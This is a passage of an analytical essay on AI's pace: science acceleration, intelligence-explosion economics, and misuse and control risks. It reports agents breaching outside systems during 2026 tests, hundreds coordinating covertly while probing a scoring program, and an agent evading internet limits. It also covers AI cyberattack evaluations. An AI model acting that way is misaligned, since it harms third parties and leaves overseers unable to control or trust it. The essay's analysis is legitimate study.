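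Scientists' limited attention may be one bottleneck. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) found that as a field publishes more papers, citations concentrate on those that are already famous. Scientists with too much new work to read seem to fall back on what they know, so new ideas have more trouble getting noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about errors. In a 2023 review, they found 294 papers across 17 fields whose machine-learning results were unreliable because information about the test answers had leaked into the training data. AI could also help researchers patch a failing theory when they would do better to replace it, much as astronomers kept adding circles to the Earth-centred model of the planets.

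The weakest part of the argument is the evidence of stagnation. Progress is hard to measure, and science may be slowing because the easy discoveries are gone. In that case, more production would be the right remedy.

Both sides can cite OpenAI's October release. About 360 of the manuscripts lacked full verification, and one expert spending a week on each would need seven years to check them. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

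But Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof begins with a result OpenAI announced on the day of the release and ends 41 days later. He and Claude evidently built on new machine-made mathematics within weeks. If AI systems can read and use each other's results, human attention may not limit how much gets proved, though it still limits how much people understand. This works in mathematics because Lean can reject a false step. Biology has no equivalent, and a mistaken claim about a protein can mislead other laboratories for years before an experiment exposes it.

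### Who discovered the enzyme?

A dispute from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI is already speeding up biology. Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to *The New York Times*.

Both accounts could be true. A model might find something in a laboratory's data that its members had missed, but still have needed their four years of experiments to find it. Anyone forecasting the speed of science needs to know how much longer the discovery would have taken without the model. Researchers could estimate this by giving the same data to experts who don't use AI. They could also give the model the problem without the group's findings. If it made no progress, the case would be evidence that AI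 can speed up the interpretation of experiments, but not that it can replace the experiments.

Credit is hard to assign even in work that needs no laboratory. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI took on Navier–Stokes after hearing that rivals were close to a solution. The rivals were Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been using both companies' AI tools. Buckmaster says OpenAI followed the same route, and critics accuse it of drawing on unpublished work, which it denies. Knowing that a problem is nearly solved, and roughly how, is a large advantage, so a solution found with that knowledge is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

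### What could come quickly

The quickest benefits would come where computers can check an answer and people can use it without building anything. These include proofs, faster algorithms, better analysis of existing data and corrections to published work. An AI system that improved substantially in January could produce many of these by March.

Some medical benefits could come within a year or two if they use existing treatments. In February 2020 BenevolentAI used its software to suggest that baricitinib, an arthritis drug, might help patients with COVID-19. American regulators authorised it for emergency use that November. The drug was already in production and researchers knew a good deal about its safety, so they mainly had to test whether it worked, which took only months because COVID-19 progresses quickly. People with rare genetic diseases could also benefit early, because a treatment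 that corrects the cause may have an effect obvious enough to show in a few patients.

New drugs for common, slow diseases would take much longer. To test whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease, researchers have to give it to healthy people and wait to see who becomes ill. A blood test that reliably predicted the disease could shorten the wait, but researchers would first have to follow patients for years to show that changing the test result also changes what happens to them. Drugs that slow ageing would be even harder to test. An AI system might design a drug tomorrow that adds twenty years to human life, but it would be a long time before its makers or users could be sure it worked.

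## Could AI research itself accelerate past a critical point?

AI research has fewer slow physical steps than medicine. Researchers do most of it on computers, and they can put a better model to work on its successor almost as soon as it is trained. This makes I. J. Good's intelligence explosion the strongest candidate for a real threshold in AI. Past that threshold, AI systems would improve their successors so fast that progress would keep speeding up even without more people or chips.

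I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Each improvement would make the machines better at finding the next one, but it could also make the next one harder to find. If the second effect is stronger, the machines would produce a burst of progress that fades.

### Effort against difficulty

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much AI work a laboratory gets from a fixed stock of chips. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Economists usually start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995, in which

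growth rate of *A* = *k* × (*E* to the power λ) / (*A* to the power β).

Here *E* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how progress scales with effort. At λ = 1, doubling effort doubles progress. Duplicated work lowers λ. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, doubling *A* halves the progress from a given effort.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Effort then grows in step with *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

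*A* to the power (λ − β).

Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers often express this as the ratio *r* = λ/β, with 1 as the dividing line.

Setting β = 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. At *r* = 1.2, doubling *A* doubles the research effort, which multiplies the speed of progress by 2.3. The harder ideas then halve it, leaving progress 1.15 times as fast as before, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. At *r* = 0.8, the extra effort multiplies the speed by only 1.74, the harder ideas again halve it, and the next doubling takes about 15% longer. If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones go like this:

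| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 21 months | 10 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

At *r* = 1.2, the doubling times shrink fast enough that any number of doublings would take less than eight times as long as the first one, or just under four years in this example.

The ratio determines whether progress speeds up, but how much it speeds up depends on the individual values of λ and β. If doubling the effort at most doubles progress, then *r* = 1.2 requires a β of 0.83 or less, and each doubling takes at most 11% less time than the one before.

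A value below 1 would not guarantee a quiet transition either. Suppose that *r* is 0.8 and that replacing people with AI initially multiplies research effort by 18. Progress would immediately become about ten times as fast. It would then slow down, but ten doublings would still take only about one year, compared with five years at the pace this example assumes for today.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* from past growth rates. When software improves at a steady rate, growth in effort must just offset growth in difficulty, so *r* equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes *r* exactly 1, the critical point.

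Other estimates of *r* are higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

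In the simple model, the speed-up takes much longer in the lower half of that range. With λ = 1 and a first doubling of six months, a tenfold speed-up takes about 19 months at *r* = 1.9 but four years at *r* = 1.2.

The data behind *r* are poor. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates of yearly efficiency growth across the whole development process, 3.5-fold and tenfold. If effort tripled each year, these would imply *r* values of about 1.1 and 2.1. Effort is just as hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so total effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year.

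All these estimates also come from years when people did the research and the world's stock of AI chips more than tripled each year. An explosion driven by software alone would have to happen without new chips.

### Many researchers sharing the same chips

A leading developer employs a few thousand researchers at most. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, the developer's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. But testing their ideas would require the same chips. By one estimate, 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs.

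Let *s* be the percentage by which total research effort rises when *A* rises by 1%. The earlier calculation assumed that *s* is 1. In general, progress speeds up only if *r* × *s* is greater than 1. If effort depended equally on AI labour and on a fixed supply of experiments, *s* would be 0.5. Even with *r* = 1.9, *r* × *s* would then be 0.95, so progress would not speed up.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson answer this objection in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They point out that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If that continues, the same chips can run more experiments each year, and *s* stays closer to 1.

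Their answer works if small experiments are informative. Researchers already predict how large models will behave by extrapolating from very small ones, and AI systems might learn to do this better. But small experiments help much less if an idea can be tested only near the size of the largest models. Nobody yet knows whether experiments need proportionally more computing as the largest training runs grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible, according to Chan and colleagues.

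Past algorithmic progress may also have depended on growing computing power. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for a model's main training phase improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Some improvements help only developers with enough chips to use them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which even brilliant new algorithms stop helping once the supply of chips stops growing. They also offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that developers had good reason to look for methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more chips every year, and they might have found other methods if they had needed them.

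### Each round takes time

When *r* is above 1, *A* in the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Hardly anyone believes this would happen, since software must have some limit. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore includes the distance to that limit as a separate quantity, along with the size of the first speed-up. If software could improve only a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, growth in the *r* = 1.2 example would end after roughly three years.

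Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds a different problem with the infinity. The equation treats feedback as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds, because somebody has to design, train and deploy each new version before it can help with the next. He compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps.

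In AI research, each round of self-improvement may take months. Ord proves that growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if the rounds shorten towards zero quickly enough. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a simple version in 1985 in which AI takes over improving chips. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one year because the AIs doing the research now run twice as fast, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each round takes at least a month, for example because of a training run, at most twelve fit into a year.

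This rules out the infinity, but progress can still grow faster than any exponential if each round brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Large training runs take three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model between these runs, and more efficient training would shorten them. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody knows how far either approach can go.

Ord also points out that a model in which *A* measures efficiency describes an explosion of labour and leaves out intelligence. Doubling the number of copies of a mediocre researcher may not produce better ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the same criticism, noting that in the usual model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates the share of research tasks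 AI can do from how efficiently it does them, so that more copies can't make up for an ability that AI lacks.

### While people still do part of the work

Today AI does only part of the research, so a rise in *A* increases total effort by less than it would under full automation. Cunningham and colleagues propose a test that accounts for this. They measure AI ability with Epoch's Capabilities Index and estimate from past models how much a gain in software efficiency raises it. When *r* is 1, progress becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

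They then roughly estimate the actual gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies of AI's effect on engineering found no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in an Anthropic survey published in 2026, the company's technical staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Even if that were true, it would come to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

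The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from people's impressions of their own work, and computing accounts for much of the cost of research, so research as a whole speeds up by less than its engineers do. But other uncertainties could make the feedback stronger than estimated. At 9% a point, *s* is about 0.56, which would be just enough for a self-sustaining acceleration if *r* were 1.9. The 9% is also an average, and recent gains could be larger. If half the fourfold gain, a doubling, came in the last four points, each of those points added 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

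Progress could also pass the threshold and then fall back below it. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of the development process than others, and those parts can only improve so much. For example, if a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, even a perfect programmer can at most double its speed. The parts that AI can't improve then limit overall progress, just as the slowest essential tasks limit an economy. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely.

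### What the laboratories have measured

AI could do most of the tasks in an AI lab without causing an intelligence explosion. It would also have to complete whole research projects, those projects would have to speed up progress and not just produce more code, and the speedup would have to be large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. The companies' evidence is strongest for AI's ability to do individual tasks.

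Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. Lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Both figures measure the quantity of code, and a researcher can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries.

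Anthropic has since published a more demanding measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising only at a high level. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, as the company acknowledges, and they could miss errors that they share with the model doing the research.

If Claude did its 26% share of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole process would become only about 35% faster. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with much of the remaining work. AI-led research can hardly have caused the acceleration that METR found inside Anthropic, which began around October 2025, when Claude led almost none of the research. AI assistance may have contributed to it.

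OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that AI research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its measures of coding and experiments.

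In OpenAI's November figures, agents still failed most four-to-eight-hour tasks. Their success rate had risen since March, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). If researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more of those tasks, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same.

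In October, each OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. At the company's public prices, the median researcher's daily use would have cost about $2,400. Yet the pace of progress had changed far less. The technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's own index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024.

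That comparison would miss a very recent acceleration, because work that agents did in October may improve only models released in 2027. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes more generally that an increase in research activity doesn't by itself show that science is progressing faster.

OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep the most advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. If a team's output were proportional to its size, giving up 40% of the staff would make sense only if the agents raised output by about two-thirds. That is a large gain, but well short of the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported. The answers also suggest that computing power is scarcer than people, which fits the worry about experiments.

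### Who has the ideas?

Choosing what to investigate is harder to automate than writing the code. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. Those who worked on pretraining, the main training phase, credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. According to Infobae, one said that Codex had identified key insights, and another said that his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

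Some staff complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that people have to check closely. But one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

AI has done better when a research decision has an answer that people can check. In a comparison by Favaro and Clark, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. This shows that AI can complete the whole process, but workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, so it doesn't show that AI can do research good enough to advance the field.

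Kirgis and colleagues tested complete projects from outside the AI companies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, another leading conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors, who knew the problems well enough to judge the results, rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

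Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this evidence in their essay "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two papers are a small sample, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. Kirgis has also written with Narayanan and Kapoor, so the test is independent of the AI companies but not of their critics. Even so, it is a better measure of research judgement than lines of code, because agents that can do all the engineering but reach unacceptable conclusions need a person to supply that judgement.

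### Believers and sceptics

Several people who run AI companies think the process has begun. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes Altman saying "we are now, like, in the singularity" and reports that Elon Musk agreed. The article uses "singularity" for the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own development. AI that made research 5% faster would meet that definition, so Altman and Musk could be right even if no intelligence explosion followed. Axios adds that people still choose the research goals and check the results.

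Chan and colleagues make a more careful case. Their paper's 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, but also Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field who don't work for AI companies. They accept that the gains from automation haven't reached the level needed for an explosion, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. They argue that the mechanism for an explosion is coherent, that the evidence is consistent with it, and that the stakes justify preparing now, but they don't claim that an explosion would be certain once AI could do such projects.

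In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. This would not necessarily accelerate progress, because the successor might be only slightly better and very expensive to build. METR asked about acceleration directly in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Those forecasts predate most of the 2026 evidence and may now be too low.

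Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, although he finds one credible. He lists, among common mistakes about AI timelines, the idea that AI research is just programming or just hill-climbing, which means trying many small changes and keeping those that raise a score. Current AI is good at both. If progress mostly needs new concepts, such as the idea of building machines from networks of simple artificial neurons, then automating the code and the small experiments would soon leave researchers waiting for the next concept. His objection is much weaker if progress can continue through small changes alone.

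Ramez Naam doubts that the acceleration is visible. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he judged that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks was flat. OpenAI's November figures for delegated tasks show a rise, but the company cautions that the tasks were changing, so Naam could still be right.

In their May 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor observed that AI already did a significant part of AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. They expected limits on computing and cost to slow progress, as would the need to collect data from people or act in the real world to acquire some abilities. They also worried that researchers crowd into popular ideas and neglect the ones that lead to breakthroughs. AI could make this worse if thousands of copies of one model all pursued the same ideas.

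These are good reasons to expect friction, but they don't show that *r* × *s* will stay below 1. The estimates of *r* already include some of that friction, because human researchers also faced high costs and followed fashions. The point about real-world data is stronger, because an AI system can test a faster training method in an afternoon, but it needs data from patients to learn how they respond to a drug.

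### Before AGI, or long after it

Narayanan and Kapoor admit they could be wrong about self-improvement. In their May 2025 essay, they say it might bring "some discontinuities in impact", even if most of the economy adopted the results slowly, and they call for early warning systems. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said people should take the possibility seriously, though he wasn't "particularly losing sleep over it".

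This is a significant concession from people who deny that any capability threshold will bring sudden impacts. They defend their view of AGI by separating it from self-improvement, since either could arrive long before the other. The model supports this separation, because its equation requires only that AI be good enough at improving AI, not that it be able to cook, comfort a patient or learn a new job.

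Cunningham and colleagues describe how the loop could start before AGI exists. AI might become excellent at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making training more efficient, and those gains might mostly improve AI at the same kind of task. Software, mathematics and some computational science could then advance very quickly while most other work changed slowly. Such a system would not fit any common definition of AGI. The gap might not last, however, because the system could discover a way for AI to learn efficiently on the job.

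AGI could also exist for years without starting the loop. A system as good as the median adult at every task would still be a poor AI researcher, and a million copies might mostly repeat one another's mistakes. Even with a system as good as the best researchers, there might be too few chips for experiments, or *r* might turn out to be only 0.8.

The start of an explosion would also be hard to see. At *r* = 1.2, with a first doubling of six months, the second doubling would finish only about three weeks sooner than on the old trend. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for the recent speed-up there. People inside a laboratory might need several more doublings to tell a lasting acceleration from a temporary one, and by then each doubling would take noticeably less time than the one before.

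## Would the dangers arrive as soon as the abilities do?

The same AI ability can bring benefits and dangers at very different speeds. Suppose a new model is very good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. To extort money from a hospital, a criminal would need only the model and a way into the hospital's network. To protect itself, the hospital would have to buy a product built on the model, give it access to systems that patients depend on, test each repair and find staff to install it.

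Attackers can also use a less reliable system. No hospital would keep a diagnostic tool that was wrong seven times out of ten, but a criminal might find a program useful if it broke into three networks out of ten. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, ten attempts have about a 97% chance of at least one success. As AI improves, some harmful uses may therefore become practical before useful ones that need the same skills.

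That argument is about deliberate misuse. People also fear that AI systems will escape their makers' control, or that whoever builds AGI first will dominate everyone else. These dangers may not develop at the same rate as misuse.

### Attackers don't have to reorganise

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker can skip the slow process organisations go through to adopt a technology. They were answering Derek Thompson, who accepts their forecast of slow effects on jobs but thinks AI could quickly become dangerous in many areas, including some that its developers don't foresee. Their forecast that change will take decades doesn't rule out misuse before then, so they rely on a separate argument about resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

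In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how much AI could help an attacker. It used a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first looking around to taking over the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts.

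On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. That is a solid but unremarkable improvement. But success is all or nothing for an attacker who needs the whole network, which makes smooth progress look sudden. By that measure, the success rate went from zero to three in ten.

Abilities kept improving without a new product. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. Failed attempts are also cheap. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the price of one full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85.

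But these networks were easy targets. The testers gave the models access at the start, nobody was defending the networks, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, an attacker's first failure may alert the defenders and spoil the next nine attempts. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

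OpenAI has since made a stronger claim in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, which named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High", the level below, in February.

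"Critical" is OpenAI's own judgement, but the company acted on it by giving only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities. It could decide that Astra's level of ability required a change of plan without first settling whether Astra was AGI.

### Can defenders keep up?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders have coped with this kind of change before. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders still gained more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they tested. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for similar AI-assisted testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, and to reward people who report flaws.

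Fuzzers are a useful but incomplete precedent, because after a fuzzer finds a flaw, a skilled person still has to turn it into an attack and work through the rest of the network. The simulated network tests whether AI can do that work. If it can, the shortage of skilled attackers will no longer protect poorly defended organisations.

Resilience also has to spread through organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of slow adoption therefore counts against them, because the delays that postpone AI's benefits would also postpone the defences. A software company might repair a flaw within a day of learning about it, but a hospital may wait months to install the repair because an update could disrupt its equipment, and a small town may have nobody responsible for installing it.

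Narayanan and Kapoor admit much of this. They expect many under-defended systems to be at real risk, and they call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. They also recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites in the internet's early years. Defenders eventually recovered, but a similar period with much more capable software could do a great deal of damage before they recovered again.

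### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biological attacks worry people more than cyberattacks because an epidemic could kill millions, but they also require physical laboratory work that cyberattacks don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps with that work.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the best AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The study used a type of virus that doctors use in gene therapy.

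Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (69% to 55%), though the difference could be due to chance. They also tended to get further into each procedure. But the models often gave them wrong answers about genetic material, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The result is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that a very large effect is unlikely, at least for beginners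 using those models, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The trial also can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist who could spot the wrong answers.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026. But this trial supports the idea that the need for physical work can delay dangers as well as benefits. High scores on written biology tests had led many people to expect more. An attacker would still have some advantage over a drug company, which must run years of human trials after its laboratory work.

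### Power that nobody meant to give

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different answer to the fear that AI will escape human control. In their May 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that people decide how much power an AI system gets and can therefore keep it as a tool, however capable it becomes, and refuse to let it act without oversight. Firms have strong business reasons to do so, and regulators can add more. Those reasons would remain when AI reached a level that somebody called AGI, so Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a critical point beyond which people couldn't stay in control. They say in their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that staying in control doesn't require drastic policies.

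This argument assumes that people know how much power they have handed over, but in the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies discovered that they hadn't known.

OpenAI found that its agents had broken into another company's systems in July during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which investigated, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training got around the limits on its internet access.

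Nobody at these companies had decided to let the agents into outside systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a properly sealed test would have kept the agents in. At Anthropic, the cause was partly an ordinary mistake in setting up the tests. In that sense, the incidents support the claim that a system's power comes from its surroundings.

But the same mistake would have been harmless with a weaker model, which couldn't have exploited it. In the simulated company network, every model began with the same access. Opus 4.6 typically got halfway, while Mythos Preview sometimes took over the whole network. Capability is not the same as power, but the same permissions give a system more power as it becomes more capable.

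If so, each barrier has its own threshold, the level of capability a system needs to get through it. There is no reason to expect all the barriers to fail at once, or any of them to fail on the day AI meets a definition of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that no single critical point exists. Their claim that people can keep control "regardless of capability level" is weaker, because a more capable system leaves less room for mistakes.

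The timing is also a problem for their argument about business incentives, which concerns products firms choose to deploy. These agents were in tests and training, and one of Anthropic's models was internal. A company has to give a system some access to find out what it can do, so this kind of danger can arise before any customer benefits from the system.

The incidents fall well short of an AI takeover. METR judged that the agents in the July attack were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. That goal was enough to lead them somewhere they weren't supposed to go, without any ambition to rule the world. The companies regained control, and OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and stopped more of it in September. That OpenAI was willing to accept those delays is evidence for the incentives that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

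However, people can only take power back after they notice they have lost it. The company that OpenAI's agents attacked disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI took until July 20 to find that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's faulty tests dated back to April, about three months before it disclosed the breaches. Those delays didn't lead to disaster, but they would matter far more with a system that was better at hiding what it had done, or that could do irreversible damage within hours.

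### How much is a head start worth?

Some people think the first country or company to build AGI could use it to dominate the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough for world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". The history of the atomic bomb suggests that being first may not be enough to gain one. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, but it had only about 50 bombs by 1948 and didn't stop the Soviet Union from testing its own in 1949.

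Narayanan and Kapoor expect any lead in AI to be much shorter. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI systems, and most work for private companies, which can't keep secrets the way a wartime government laboratory could. In May 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones.

Rivals sometimes catch up much faster. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the AI Security Institute found the two about equally good at cyberattacks. The institute thinks this ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, so a rival may acquire it without specifically trying to.

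Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, take longer to catch up. Estimates of the lag come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (May 2026), the AI Security Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), and *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum analysis of 17 benchmarks.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
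| Epoch AI | Epoch's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

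The longer lags may be closer to the truth. Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without making it more useful. Private questions are harder to prepare for. The LessWrong analysis speculates that the gap in real work is larger still.

The estimates also differ on the trend. The AI Security Institute found that the lag in cyber ability had shrunk from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The LessWrong analysis found that the overall lag had grown since January 2025, and Epoch AI had earlier put it at three months. The institute's comparison covers only models from before Mythos Preview's jump, and the institute warns that open models may not repeat that jump on the same schedule.

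All the estimates of the lag are under a year. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, a four-month lead means tasks twice as long, and an eight-month lead means four times as long. Leads of that size would be a great commercial advantage, but they don't sound like enough to conquer the world.

A leader's real advantage could be larger than the table suggests, because most of these estimates measure the lag between public releases. Companies often have a model for months before they release it, and a company that expected to dominate the world might not release its best model at all. Keeping the model private could also slow down any followers that depend on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested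 GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, though Graphistry hasn't proved this and Z.ai didn't comment.

Narayanan and Kapoor have another reply, which would apply even if the lead were longer. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that countries gain more from using a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding points out that Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading industrial power by spreading machine tools and engineering skills through its economy. Japan later led much of the electronics industry without overtaking the United States, where firms adopted computers more widely.

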